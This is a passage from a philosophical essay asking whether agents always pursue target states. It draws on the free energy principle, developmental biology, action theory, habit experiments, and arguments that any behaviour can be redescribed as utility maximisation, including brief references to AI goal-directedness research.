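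The philosopher Kathryn Nave made a related criticism in 2025. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) present her as arguing that such mathematical descriptions may be useful but can't identify which systems produce their own boundaries and constraints. Pendulums, power grids and candles may all have a steady pattern of likely states. A defender could accept this and reply that a theory of what all persisting things have in common needn't explain how each one is made. That reply is reasonable, but a defender who makes it can no longer claim that the theory explains what makes something an agent.

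### When the likely states change

In its standard form, the principle assumes that a system settles into a non-equilibrium steady state. Energy keeps flowing through it and its condition keeps changing, but the probability of finding it in any given condition stays the same. That may be roughly true of an adult's body temperature from one month to the next, but it is false of a person's height, since being 110 centimetres tall is likely at five and practically impossible at twenty-five.

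Di Paolo and colleagues argue that the assumption is incompatible with their enactive approach, in which an organism's history can change its state space as well as its state. Learning, growth and metamorphosis can alter which variables matter, which constraints hold and how the organism responds. For example, a potter who gets used to a new kind of clay notices differences she couldn't feel before, and she can fail in new ways.

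They trace the conflict to Di Paolo's notion of adaptivity. To turn away from the boundary of its viability region, they say, a system has to change its own parameters or its relation to the environment, so it cannot remain in a steady state. This step is doubtful, as the room with two limits shows. Its heater turns on as the temperature approaches 18 degrees. We can call that a change of parameter, but we can also include the heater in a single rule that holds all year. If the weather keeps varying in the same way, the room's temperature can have the same distribution decade after decade, even though the controller turns on the heater every cold night. Growth and learning are better evidence for their case, because a child who has learned to read does not return to an earlier state the way a room does when it warms up again.

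One of several replies from defenders of the principle is to take a longer view. In 2017 the philosopher Andy Clark suggested treating a whole life cycle as a strategy for minimising free energy. A butterfly has normally been a caterpillar and then a pupa, so none of these stages need be surprising for an animal of that kind. Di Paolo and colleagues answer that the moves between stages would then have to follow a settled pattern too, and that this can't be true of people who take up something new. An average over a whole life also can't guide an animal at a particular stage. Being under water is fairly likely over a toad's whole life, but an adult toad needs air, so it needs a distribution for its present stage.

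In another reply, Wanja Wiese and Friston wrote in 2021 that the steady state may be relative to the period over which we observe the system. For example, a schoolboy's height hardly changes in a week, and his habits may be stable for a term. Di Paolo and colleagues respond that we then need another theory to explain when one steady period ends, what happens before the next begins, and what counts as going wrong in between. The principle would still be useful, but only for periods when little changes.

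More recent versions of the free energy principle, by Friston and others, assign probabilities to paths through time instead of to states, so they needn't assume a steady state. This answers the objection about steady states as far as the mathematics goes. But paths are even easier to find than steady states, since everything with a history has followed one. To say that an organism aims at a path, we would need to know what it does when something pushes it off.

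### Regulating a path

In the 1950s, the embryologist Conrad Waddington introduced the word "homeorhesis" for the regulation of a path, in contrast to homeostasis, the regulation of a state. He compared a developing part of an embryo to a ball rolling down a hillside with branching valleys. If something pushes the ball up the side of its valley, the ball returns to its path along the valley floor, but at a point further downhill than where it was pushed.

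Children's growth often works like this. After an illness that slows their growth, many children grow unusually fast until they are back near the curve they were following before. Suppose a girl's usual curve r(t) rises by 6 centimetres a year, and an illness leaves her height x 4 centimetres below it. If

dx/dt = dr/dt + k(r − x),

with k at 0.5 per year, she grows by 7.6 centimetres in the next year and is then only 2.4 centimetres behind. A controller that defended a fixed height would have tried to keep her at the height she had when she fell ill.

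A defender of targets can therefore let the target change over time, like the setting of a thermostat with a timer. But a path, like a state, may be stored as a reference or may only be something the system returns to. In 1963 the growth researcher James Tanner suggested that the brain compares a child's actual size with the right size for the child's age. In 1994 Jeffrey Baron and colleagues tested this in rabbits by applying a growth-slowing steroid directly to the growth plate, the layer of cartilage where a bone lengthens, in one leg. After they stopped the drug, that growth plate caught up by growing faster than the one in the other leg. If the brain had been responding only to the size of the whole body, growth would presumably have sped up in both legs.

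Growth plates slow down with age, apparently because their cells can divide only a limited number of times. A plate that the drug has held back has more growth left than an untreated one, so it grows faster for a while. The bone can therefore return to its normal growth path without anything comparing it with a growth curve. The experiment doesn't rule out such a comparison elsewhere in the body, but catching up doesn't by itself show that one takes place.

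Homeorhesis also requires a path that exists before the organism takes it. Caterpillars have been turning into moths for millions of years, so if a cold week delays one, we can say what getting back on course would mean. A woman who gives up the law to breed goats has left one path, but she may have no established path to return to if her first herd dies. Tracing her life afterwards and calling the result her path would be the same mistake as calling every blood pressure reading a new set point.

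### What is the organism maintaining?

The organisational account seems better able to accommodate change because it doesn't require a fixed temperature or height. On this account, an organism's purpose is to maintain its own organisation, in which material constraints produce and maintain one another. But that organisation can also change, as it does when a tadpole becomes a toad.

Cuciniello separates two versions of the account. In the minimal model, an organism maintains a stable organisation, and all regulation serves to keep that organisation stable. If someone loses a kidney, for example, the other grows larger and does the work of both. The regulative model also allows regulation to change the organisation, by adding or removing functions.

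The minimal model offers a good answer to an old puzzle about purpose in nature. If an organism is both the cause and the effect of itself, as Kant held, then the cause and the effect must be the same thing. The philosopher Thomas Teufel argues that nothing made of parts can meet this requirement, because the parts change between cause and effect. Cuciniello replies, on behalf of the minimal model, that the organism stays the same in the relations between its constraints. The heart needs the oxygen that the lungs take in, and the lungs need the blood that the heart pumps. This dependence lasts while the cells of both organs are replaced, and each step in it is an ordinary case of one part affecting another. Cuciniello concludes that the minimal model gives purpose a narrow place in nature, because the only purpose it includes is staying the same. The model is a theory of physiology and does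 not cover development.

Leonardo Bich and Derek Skillings apply the regulative model to development. They argue that a tadpole's purpose at each stage is to maintain the organisation it has at that stage, not to become a frog, so no stage is "intermediate" to a proper one. This avoids explaining the tadpole by a frog that doesn't exist yet. But it makes metamorphosis puzzling, because if the tadpole's purpose is to maintain its gills and tail, it defeats that purpose when it breaks them down.

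Perhaps a changing organism's purpose is only to go on existing in whatever form, but that doesn't explain why a tadpole becomes a frog rather than a bigger tadpole. Cuciniello notices that writers on the organisational account sometimes describe an organism's goal as its existence in general and sometimes as the particular conditions that make its existence possible. The two amount to the same thing in a stable organism, but they differ in a tadpole. The particular conditions are also unsatisfactory as the tadpole's goal, because it is about to destroy them.

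If materials, organs and relations all change, what makes the frog the same animal? James DiFrisco and Matteo Mossio answer that an unbroken causal process links one organisation to the next, and that the organism has closure throughout, although no particular constraint has to survive. This may be enough to identify the animal over time, but it does not give the animal a target, because any change it could survive would meet the condition. The condition is closer to a permitted region whose boundaries move, and the animal has to stay within the limits that apply at each moment.

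A very early embryo may not meet even this condition. Laura Nuño de la Rosa points out that a fertilised egg is an integrated whole, but that the cells of a very early vertebrate embryo are not yet integrated with one another in the way closure requires. For a time, the embryo can still split into twins. Bich and Skillings reply that development begins only once the cells have formed a single organism, so on their view it does not start with the fertilised egg. Cuciniello suggests reconciling the two views by treating the whole life cycle as the organised system.

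Tiago Rama argues that self-maintenance can't explain why one stage of development leads to another, and that development needs its own theory of purpose. In his view, development is directed at the future, though that future may be a range of possible forms instead of a single adult one. That would bring back a target, at least as a range of forms the organism has yet to reach.

Cuciniello's deepest worry about the regulative model is where its goals come from. The parts that start metamorphosis respond to conditions that the tadpole's other parts don't determine. If natural selection fixed those conditions, the tadpole seems to carry out goals it had no share in setting, and its purposes are less its own than the account implies. Organisational theorists base norms on how an organism maintains itself now, so they can't easily reply that a norm can belong to an animal whatever its origin,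 just as a brainstem can use a reference that evolution gave it. Cuciniello tentatively suggests looking at the lineage over evolutionary time, since organisms help to shape the conditions under which later generations evolve.

### Agents that change their own goals

For some writers, an agent's changing goals are part of what makes it an agent. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, define natural agency as a living system's ability to start actions according to its own internal norms. They hold that organisms set their own goals, and that an organism's goals, the actions open to it and the affordances around it all shape one another. Suppose a crow learns to pull food from a narrow tube with a hooked twig. The food is now within reach, hooked twigs are worth having, and the crow may start looking for twigs when no food is in sight, a goal nobody could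 have identified by examining the crow and the wood separately.

An agent's target might change in this way even if the agent has one at every moment. Always having a target doesn't imply always having the same target, just as everyone having a mother doesn't imply that one woman is everyone's mother. The crow is therefore a counterexample only to the claim that agents have fixed targets.

This still leaves the question of how an agent comes to adopt one new goal and not another. If it consults a higher goal, that goal is its real target. If it consults nothing, setting a goal is hard to distinguish from being knocked off course. Jaeger and colleagues describe organisms as setting competing strategies against each other and dropping those that do badly, much as natural selection does with variants in a population. The random reorganisation of control loops in Powers's theory is a similar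 idea. But this process needs a standard for what counts as doing badly, and Jaeger and colleagues accept a minimum one, that the right thing to do is what keeps the organism alive. So the crow can revise almost any particular goal, but only within limits it didn't choose.

They also conclude that no algorithm could be an agent, because a program can deal only with problems that its rules already define. An organism's changing goals don't support this conclusion by themselves. In Powers's theory, an organism acquires new references while its method of reorganising stays the same, so a fixed rule can produce goals that the rule doesn't contain. Their case therefore depends on their further argument that the process by which an organism finds out what is relevant to it cannot be fully formalised.

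López-Díaz and Gershenson separate agency from the ability to change norms. They distinguish four conditions, which seem to differ in the target they require.

| Condition | What it requires | What it seems to require of a target |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system regenerates the constraints it consists of, while exchanging matter with its surroundings | Nothing beyond continuing to regenerate them |
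| Goal-directedness | The system tends to maintain itself in ways that keep it viable | Limits, or a state it returns to |
| Agency | The system uses anticipations of its own to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings | A way of telling better futures from worse ones |
| Open-endedness | The system rebuilds the variables, means of action and norms that define its future viability | Standards that can themselves change |

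They arrive at these conditions by deleting relations from a diagram of a complete self-producing organisation. This gives a partial order, in which some organisations contain everything that others do and some can't be compared. They warn against reading this order as a series of evolutionary stages. They also reject the idea that returning to a preferred state is enough for agency. If it were, anything would count as an agent if an observer could find a state it seemed to prefer, and that would include the governor.

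An account that separates agency from open-endedness can more easily count organisms with fixed goals as agents than one that makes goal-setting part of agency. A monk who keeps the same vows for fifty years is no less an agent than one who leaves the monastery, and a mosquito may be acting even if she looks for blood in the same way as all her ancestors did. On López-Díaz and Gershenson's account, the monk and the mosquito can both be agents as long as they anticipate. Jaeger and colleagues, who attribute agency to all organisms, have to find some sense in which the mosquito sets her own goals.

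Anticipation is hard to define in such simple creatures. López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that a closed organisation already has a primitive form of it once we take into account that its parts act, decay and regenerate at different speeds. But they also say that some autonomous systems are not agents, so there must be a way to tell a system that anticipates from one in which slow processes merely preserve the effects of past events. They propose several experimental signs, which they call provisional. One could test for anticipation by giving a cell a harmless chemical shortly before each dose of salt, and later giving the chemical alone. If the cell then began to protect itself, that would be some evidence of anticipation. The evidence would be stronger if the cell stopped responding once the chemical no longer came before the salt, since a cell that had become more sensitive to everything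 would probably keep responding.

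## Do human actions always aim at an end state?

We can be more confident that people anticipate than that cells do. A man who takes an umbrella under a grey sky can say what weather he expects and what the umbrella is for. Because people can state their ends, the view that agents pursue targets seems easy to defend for human action.

### Acting for a reason

Donald Davidson proposed in 1963 that to act intentionally is to act for a reason, which consists of a desire and a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Larry might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. That would give him another reason to go, but it doesn't explain his visit if he went for the haircut. Davidson thought the difference could only be that the desire for a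 haircut caused Larry to go and the desire for cream soda did not.

Anscombe, writing six years earlier, held that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. She did not define action by its causes. In her example, a man is moving his arms up and down. Asked why, he could answer that he is operating a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he could answer that he is pumping water into a house, and then that the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people inside. Each answer describes the same action more broadly. If he says he wasn't aware that he was pumping water, he wasn't pumping it intentionally. On her account, the agent's understanding of what he is doing helps to make it the action it is.

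Larry and the man at the pump each want to bring about a state, shorter hair in one case and the deaths of the people in the house in the other. But Davidson's formula, as *Davidson on Pure Intending* quotes it, doesn't mention states. Someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude "toward actions of a certain kind" and believes that what she is doing is of that kind. A woman who dances because she feels like dancing fits the formula, whether or not she wants the dancing to lead to anything. Anscombe accepted "for no particular reason" as an answer to her question, so on her account a man can doodle intentionally without any end. Since neither account requires a target state, those who think every action has one must identify it in cases like these, which seem to lack one.

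### The driver who lets the car roll

Davidson described a case that his theory has trouble with. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement that they would justify, but he didn't loosen his grip intentionally.

Most defenders of the theory reply that the desire must cause the movement in the right way, but they disagree about what the right way is. Frankfurt concluded that they were wrong to look at what came before the movement. In his view, a movement is an action because the agent guides it while it happens. The climber was not guiding his fingers, since he would not have worked them free if the rope had been sticky.

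The driver coasting downhill shows how little guidance may involve. In a passage Carter quotes, Frankfurt says the driver is acting because he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and can do so fairly effectively. Frankfurt also required that the guidance be the agent's own. When a man's pupils adjust to the light, a mechanism inside him guides the adjustment, not the man himself. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) likewise recommends abandoning attempts to repair causal theories and starting from the intuition that control identifies agency.

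An intervention has to be "necessary" for something, but this only requires that there be some outcomes the driver would prevent, not one he prefers to all the others. A driver who has nowhere to go and is just enjoying the ride would still brake for a child or steer away from a ditch. A driver on his way to his sister's house does have an ordinary end state. Frankfurt could agree, because he was arguing about what makes the coasting an action, not about whether drivers have destinations.

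We can't tell from his inactivity which kind of driver he is, though. Someone who wanted to go exactly 30 miles an hour would also leave the controls alone if the car was already doing 30. To tell the two apart, we would have to change the slope. If the road flattened and the car slowed to 25, the driver with the target would press the accelerator, and the one who was content with any safe speed might not. Frankfurt says only that the man is satisfied, which could be true of either driver.

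### Walking home and going for a walk

In *Midlife Crisis*, Setiya (2014) calls an activity "telic" if it aims at a point at which it will be complete. Walking home is telic because it is complete when you get home. Going for a walk with no destination is "atelic" because no outcome would complete it, even though you will eventually stop. Setiya's other examples of atelic activities include spending time with friends and living a decent life.

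The distinction may come from Aristotle. In a difficult passage of the *Metaphysics*, he contrasts learning, which is incomplete while it is going on, with seeing. Someone learning a thing has not yet learned it, whereas someone who is seeing has already seen. Awkwardly, Aristotle lists walking with the incomplete activities, but Setiya follows the scholar Aryeh Kosman in taking him to mean walking from one place to another.

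The walker may want exercise or fresh air, and Setiya reads Schopenhauer as assuming that we only ever do such activities as a means to something we can complete. Some walkers do want only the effects, and would gladly stay at home if a pill left them as fit and refreshed as an hour on the hills. A walker who would still rather go out wants something more. Setiya thinks that people need some activities they value for more than their effects, because someone who cares only about projects keeps trying to finish the things that give her life a purpose.

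The same activity can be described as working toward an end state or as having none. In MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, Setiya says this is true of most of what we do, and that he may be finishing an article and doing philosophy in the same hour. So the fact that an activity has an end state doesn't show that the person is doing it for the sake of that state. It would help to know whether Setiya keeps doing philosophy after he finishes the article.

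Atelic activities, such as walking, are a good counterexample to the claim that every action aims at a finish. But a thermostat has a target even though it never finishes. A walker might be maintaining a condition in the same way. If she comes to a gate, she opens it, and if she stops to tie a shoelace, she sets off again. We could say that her target is to be walking.

This is true in a way, but the "target" is only the activity under another name. A room can be two degrees from the thermostat's setting or five, but the woman tying her shoelace is not at some distance from walking that shrinks as she stands up. She does have more ordinary targets, such as the spot where she puts each foot and perhaps one tree and then another. Those targets explain her steps but not why she is out walking, since different steps would have done just as well.

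Some Chinese philosophers went further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on one reading of the *Daode Jing*, the ideal way of acting is neither involuntary nor directed at a goal. The *Zhuangzi* describes a butcher, Ding, who works in such harmony with his task that he no longer has to think about it or make an effort. But Ding still cuts up the ox, so his case may show only that an expert can pursue an end without thinking about it.

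### Kicking the door

A man jams his finger in a door and kicks the door. In 1991 the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse collected similar examples, including jumping for joy, gouging the eyes out of a hated person's portrait, and rolling in a dead wife's clothes. She called such actions "arational", meaning that the person acts intentionally but not for a reason, and would not have acted this way without the emotion. Bloom reports in *Explaining Emotional Outbursts* that she thought any belief that could complete the usual explanation would have to be absurd. For example, someone who tears up a photograph would have to believe that the photograph was the person it shows.

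Michael Smith replied that the explanation needs no absurd belief. The widower wants to roll in his wife's clothes, and he believes that he can do so by rolling in these clothes. Grief explains why he has this desire, which in turn explains what he does. Scarantino and Nielsen (2015) reject this kind of reply in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*. They argue that a desire paired with a belief is neither necessary nor sufficient to cause emotional actions.

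Smith's explanation may be correct, but the desire he describes is a desire to roll in the clothes and need not be a desire for any state that the rolling would produce. If it isn't, he has saved Davidson's theory by relying on the part that doesn't require a target state.

Wiegman (2020), in *Emotional Actions Without Goals*, raises a different objection, that we can always invent a desire to fit whatever an angry person has just done. He tries to make the question testable by separating two functions of a goal.

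1. It selects behaviour. Someone who wants a cold beer walks to the refrigerator because she has the information that this will bring her closer to one. If she knew there was none in the house, she would do something else.
2. It determines when the behaviour has succeeded. Once she has drunk the beer, that goal no longer explains what she does.

Wiegman says that an action has a goal when one representation does both jobs. He thinks that in anger, different representations can do them. His main evidence comes from experiments on displaced aggression, in which people take out their anger on someone who did not cause it. In a typical experiment, researchers gave half the participants difficult anagrams to solve while jarring music played and a frustrated voice kept interrupting them. The others had easy anagrams and soft music. Then an assistant who had no part in this either behaved faultlessly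 or made some reading mistakes and politely told the participant that his score was below average. The participants then rated the assistant, believing that the rating would affect her chances of a summer internship.

| | Faultless assistant | Assistant who made mistakes and reported a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy anagrams, soft music | No harsh rating | No harsh rating |
| Hard anagrams, jarring music, interruptions | No harsh rating | Harsh rating |

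No single goal easily fits all four results. If the participants wanted to punish the assistant for her mistakes, the calm ones should have done so too. If anger made participants want to raise their own status by putting somebody down, the angry ones should also have rated the faultless assistant badly.

Wiegman explains this by proposing that anger contains a mechanism that monitors how much weight other people give to one's welfare. When they seem to give it too little, the mechanism issues a general command to "move against" whoever or whatever is in the way. The person may carry this out skilfully, but nothing checks whether hurting this target will put right what made him angry. A bad rating for the assistant might not calm him down, even if an apology from the rude experimenter would. Smith could answer that moving against an obstacle is itself the goal, but Wiegman compares it to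 a footstep. A walker guides each step to a particular spot even when she has no destination, so a goal for each step doesn't show that the whole walk has one.

The experiments are weaker evidence than this suggests. A participant in a bad mood may honestly have thought the assistant's mistakes were serious, in which case he had the ordinary aim of giving his opinion. Wiegman admits that his examples are not conclusive.

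Even if Wiegman's model is right, it rules out less than his title suggests. He says that a thermostat has no goal, because it has no information that turning on the heater will warm the room, and that assumption is built into the way it works. Yet a thermostat is the clearest case of something with a stored reference. Wiegman's anger mechanism also has a reference, which is the weight that others ought to give to one's welfare. A gap between that reference and what the mechanism detects triggers it. So the angry man may have a target that he doesn't know about and that kicking the door does nothing to reach, but he has no end that he could give as his reason.

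It is harder to find a target state in jumping for joy than in acting out of anger. Something would appease the anger, but joy doesn't seem to indicate that anything is wrong, and people stop jumping when the feeling fades or their legs get tired.

### Refraining

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered an official who could calm a murderous mob by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. If the official's goal is to minimize violations of people's rights, he ought to punish the man, since the mob will otherwise violate the rights of many others. But he might instead treat the man's rights as what Nozick called a side constraint, which limits what he may do in pursuit of any goal. He then leaves the man alone, even though more people's rights will be violated as a result.

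Perhaps his real aim is to avoid doing wrong himself. We can test this with a case in which one person would commit all the wrongs. Suppose a woman who never lies learns that unless she tells one lie today, she will tell five tomorrow. She should lie today if her end is to tell as few lies as possible, but she will refuse if she treats the prohibition on lying as a side constraint. Nor does it help to say that her end is not to be lying now, because she would achieve that just as well by falling asleep, and nobody would count that as a particular success in pursuing her aims. Some scale of values might still reproduce all her choices, but that would not show that she was trying to achieve a higher value on it.

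Still, side constraints usually apply to people who are already trying to do something. A shopkeeper who gives the right change is trying to sell groceries, and honesty limits how he sells them, much as a safety filter limits how a robot drives to its charger. Such cases show that ends aren't the only things that guide conduct, but not that anyone can act without an end.

A person can refrain from doing something without aiming at an end state. Suppose a woman alone in the kitchen sees an open letter addressed to her brother. She is curious, but she doesn't read it. The letter remains unread, but it would also have been unread if she had never come in. Nor is she trying to ensure that nobody reads it. If her brother walked in and read it aloud, she would not have failed at anything. She refrains because the letter is his, which is a good reason but not an outcome she hopes to produce.

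Philosophers disagree about whether omissions are actions, so one could object to the example by denying that refraining is acting. But the woman in the kitchen clearly differs from someone who never notices the letter, because she would pull her hand back if it strayed toward the page. By Frankfurt's standard she is guiding what she does, as the driver is when he lets the car roll.

### Working for food one no longer wants

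All of these cases depend on judgements about what someone's reasons are. Psychologists have developed a way of testing whether an animal is working for a particular outcome, even when it can't tell us. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, points out how closely their theories match Davidson's. The value of the reward corresponds to the desire. A sense of what the action accomplishes corresponds to the belief, and one early measure of this is

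ΔP = p(reward if the animal acts) − p(reward if it does not).

If a rat gets a pellet in 40 per cent of the periods when it presses a lever and in 10 per cent of the periods when it doesn't, ΔP is 0.3. A rat that presses to get pellets should press less if ΔP falls to zero or if it stops wanting pellets.

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested whether rats would keep pressing a lever after they stopped wanting the food it had earned them. Hungry rats earned one kind of pellet by pressing the lever and received another kind for free. The experimenters then put some rats off the earned pellets by injecting them with a drug that made them ill after eating those pellets, and put the others off the free pellets in the same way. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered food, those that had been put off the earned pellets pressed it less than the others.

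Withholding the pellets during the test prevented the rats from learning on the spot that pressing now had an unpleasant result. They had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that the lever produced these pellets and that the pellets were now disgusting. The free pellets ruled out the possibility that illness had simply made the rats less active.

A year later, Adams reported that more training could remove the effect. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the pellets disgusted them, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked them. Psychologists call this a habit, meaning that the sight of the lever sets off the pressing whatever the food's current value. Saying that these rats had come to want to press the lever for its own sake only renames the fact that they kept pressing, unless we have some other sign of such a desire.

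Habits have been harder to produce in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had volunteers press buttons for snacks and then eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. People who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but people who had trained for three days did not. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments using several tasks, including two attempts to repeat the 2009 result. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to changes in the outcome's value in any of them. A 2022 study planned jointly by four laboratories also found no overall effect of the amount of training.

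People may form habits that they can override if they have a moment to think. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues taught volunteers which key to press for each of several symbols and then changed some of the keys. When the volunteers had enough time, they pressed the new keys. When they had to respond within a few tenths of a second, those who had practised for days often pressed the old ones. This experiment changed the correct response rather than the value of a reward, so it doesn't directly test the same thing as the earlier studies. But it suggests that those studies may have missed habits because participants had time to correct themselves. Apparent evidence of habits can also be hard to interpret. Someone who keeps working for a snack she no longer wants may have a strong habit, or she may just not have been paying attention to what she was working for.

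Are habits exercises of agency? Liljeholm wants a measure of agency that doesn't depend on what the agent happens to want at the moment. She proposes "instrumental divergence", the degree to which the available actions lead to different outcomes. If T₁ and T₂ are the probabilities of each outcome o under two actions, and T* is their average, it is

½ Σ T₁(o) log₂[T₁(o)/T*(o)] + ½ Σ T₂(o) log₂[T₂(o)/T*(o)].

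Suppose one lever gives food 70 per cent of the time, the other gives water 70 per cent of the time, and each otherwise gives nothing. The divergence is 0.7 bits. If both levers gave food and water equally often, it would be zero. A rat that was equally hungry and thirsty might have no reason to prefer one pair of levers now, but only the first pair would let it switch to water after a large meal. People seem to value this kind of control. Norton and Liljeholm had volunteers choose between gambling environments, and a model that counted divergence as a reward in itself predicted their choices better than models based only on money.

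This is a useful measure of what an agent could do with its surroundings, but it doesn't measure what the agent does. The rats that have earned 100 and 500 pellets have the same lever, and it makes the same difference to what they get, but only one of them adjusts its pressing to what it wants.

Philosophers who follow Frankfurt can count habits as actions more easily. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) reports that recent theories of this kind aim to cover passive, automatic and habitual actions without requiring a mental state to cause them, though it finds the existing versions unsatisfactory and prefers Anscombe's approach. Suppose a woman sets out for the market on a Saturday and, from habit, takes the turning for her office. She signals, stays in her lane and slows down for a cyclist, all of which involve guidance and most of which involve targets, but being at the office is not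 an end she has that morning. Anscombe, borrowing a phrase from an ancient text, would say that "the mistake is in the performance", since the woman's plan is sound and she is failing to carry it out. She is therefore acting, even though for the moment her direction does not depend on where she wants to go.

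## Can every agent be redescribed as pursuing a target?

A defender of targets can reply that whatever a system does, its behaviour perfectly serves some goal. The woman who takes the turning for her office on a Saturday doesn't want to be there, but we could still say that she is pursuing the office for a few minutes. Similarly, the coasting driver could be pursuing a safe descent, and the man with the sore finger a kicked door. Every supposed counterexample would then have a target, and "keeping within limits" would only be another way of describing the pursuit of one.

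### A goal for any behaviour

The reply is correct as far as it goes, and the proof is short. Call everything that a system does its history. A utility function is a rule that gives each possibility a number according to how good it is. Define one by

U(h) = 1 if h is the history that occurred, and U(h) = 0 for any other history.

By this standard, no system could do better than it does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* follows the researcher Rohin Shah in using this point to argue that consistent preferences are not enough to make a machine goal-directed.

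Another version also covers what the system would have done in other circumstances. AI Impacts describes a creature that twitches on the ground. Its utility function returns 1 if it does what it would in fact do in each situation, where a situation is the entire history of the world so far. If we prod the creature and it twitches differently, the function already includes that response. A stone also maximises a function of this kind by lying still.

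Suppose the creature twitches 100 times, each time to the left or to the right. It could do this in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, and for each way there is a utility function that ranks it highest. We can't tell which function the creature has until it has moved, and then only by copying down what it did. Stating the function takes 100 yes-or-no answers, as many as stating the twitches. The description "It keeps the room at 20 degrees" needs only one number, and if we know the weather, we can use it to predict a whole winter's heating.

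In this sense every agent has a target, but so does every stone. Having a target could still be necessary for agency, since a necessary condition can be one that everything meets. But being located somewhere is also necessary for agency, and it does not help explain what agency is.

### Working backwards from a controller

In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman studied a more restricted form of redescription. Optimal control theory normally starts with a cost function, such as discomfort plus fuel, and looks for the control law that minimises it. Kalman posed the inverse problem of starting with a control law and finding all the cost functions for which it is optimal. He considered linear systems with a single control, and cost functions made of squared quantities with constant weights.

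The proportional heater shows how much this leaves open. When it is 5 degrees outside and the dial is at 20, the heating is u = 0.9(20 − x) and the room settles at 18.5. Over the long run, this law minimises

0.99(x − 18.5)² + (u − 1.35)²,

as if the heater wanted the room at 18.5 degrees and wanted to supply 1.35 degrees of heat per hour. But the same law also minimises

0.99(x − 20)² + (u + 13.5)²,

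as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees while cooling it by 13.5 degrees per hour, and settled for a compromise. Any temperature will serve as the preferred one if we pair it with a suitable preferred rate of heating. The heater's behaviour in this weather therefore can't tell us which temperature it is aiming at.

None of these cost functions still fits the heater when the weather changes. At −5 degrees outside, a controller that measured the outdoor temperature and minimised any of them would let the room fall only to 18.4 degrees, but the actual heater lets it fall to 17.5. A defender could write a new cost function for each outdoor temperature, but the result would begin to look like a list of what the heater does.

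Kalman also proved that some stable control laws are not optimal for any cost function of this kind. He showed that a stable law is optimal for some such function if and only if the size of its return difference is at least one at every frequency. The return difference measures how much a feedback loop reduces the effect of a disturbance, so the loop must never magnify a disturbance, fast or slow. For slow changes in the weather, the heated room's return difference is 10, because the room's temperature shifts by one degree when the street's shifts by ten.

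Suppose an electrician wires a weak heater backwards, so that it adds 0.05 degrees per hour for every degree by which the room is above its setting. The leak still brings the room to a steady temperature, but the return difference for slow changes is only 0.5, and the room's temperature shifts by two degrees for each degree of change outside. U(h) fits this heater perfectly, but none of Kalman's cost functions does, so his version of redescription can fail and therefore has some content.

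### Turning prohibitions into values

Moral philosophers have a similar debate about whether every moral theory is really a theory about producing the best outcome. James Dreier in 1993 and Douglas Portmore in 2007 defended a procedure now called consequentialising. It starts from the acts a theory forbids in each situation, then ranks the outcomes so that every forbidden act has a worse outcome than some permitted act. Portmore wanted to combine ordinary prohibitions with an idea he found compelling, that it can't be wrong to bring about the best available outcome.

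The woman won't tell one lie today even if it would keep her from telling five tomorrow, so her ranking must make today's lie worse than tomorrow's five. Tomorrow the ranking must change to give extra weight to the lies she tells that day. Other people need rankings that give extra weight to their own lies. The procedure can therefore reproduce her choices, but only with a separate ranking for each person at each moment, so there is no single state of the world that everybody should aim at.

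The procedure also doesn't show that the ranking explains why she refuses. Suppose that in a new case, a lie would save a stranger's life. If we can't rank the outcomes until we have asked whether the prohibition still applies, then the prohibition explains her choice, not the ranking. If she could rank them first and use the ranking to decide whether to lie, it would be more plausible that she had been pursuing good outcomes all along.

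### Restrictions that restore content

Saying that a system pursues a target is informative only if we limit what can count as a target. One way is to allow only states, and not the routes by which a system reaches them. Suppose a dog spends the afternoon walking from the kitchen to the hall, then to the garden, and back to the kitchen. If only its location matters, no fixed ranking makes every move an improvement, because the kitchen would have to be better than itself. We can still describe the dog as pursuing a target if we allow routes to count, since its target could then be to walk in a circle.

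If routes don't count as targets, the target view makes a substantive claim, but the dog may be a counterexample, and so may a woman out for a walk. Counting routes as targets avoids these counterexamples only by removing most of the claim's content, so a defender who does this can no longer make the substantive claim.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) repeats the warning that utility functions over whole histories can describe any behaviour. To avoid this, we can also require the goal to be much simpler than the behaviour it explains, or to predict behaviour we haven't yet seen. We can further require that the system could work out which actions serve the goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports a proof by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent could feasibly compute choices that meet the standard axioms of rationality. If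 a proposed goal belongs to that class, the system can't be choosing its actions by calculating what would best serve that goal.

### What a good regulator must contain

A defender could try another approach, and argue that successful regulation requires something definite inside the regulator. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, proved a theorem that people often cite for this purpose. An event s in the system and a response r from the regulator together produce an outcome z. Regulation is successful when the entropy of the outcomes,

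H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

is as low as possible, which roughly means that the outcome is as predictable as possible.

In the ferry example, the current carries the boat 0 to 11 metres downstream, and the pilot can correct by 0, 4 or 8 metres. If all twelve currents are equally likely, the best he can do is land at four positions equally often. He does this if he corrects by 0 for the weakest four currents, 4 for the next four and 8 for the strongest four. His correction is then a function of the current. In the theorem, a "model" is only a mapping of this kind, from the system's events to the regulator's actions.

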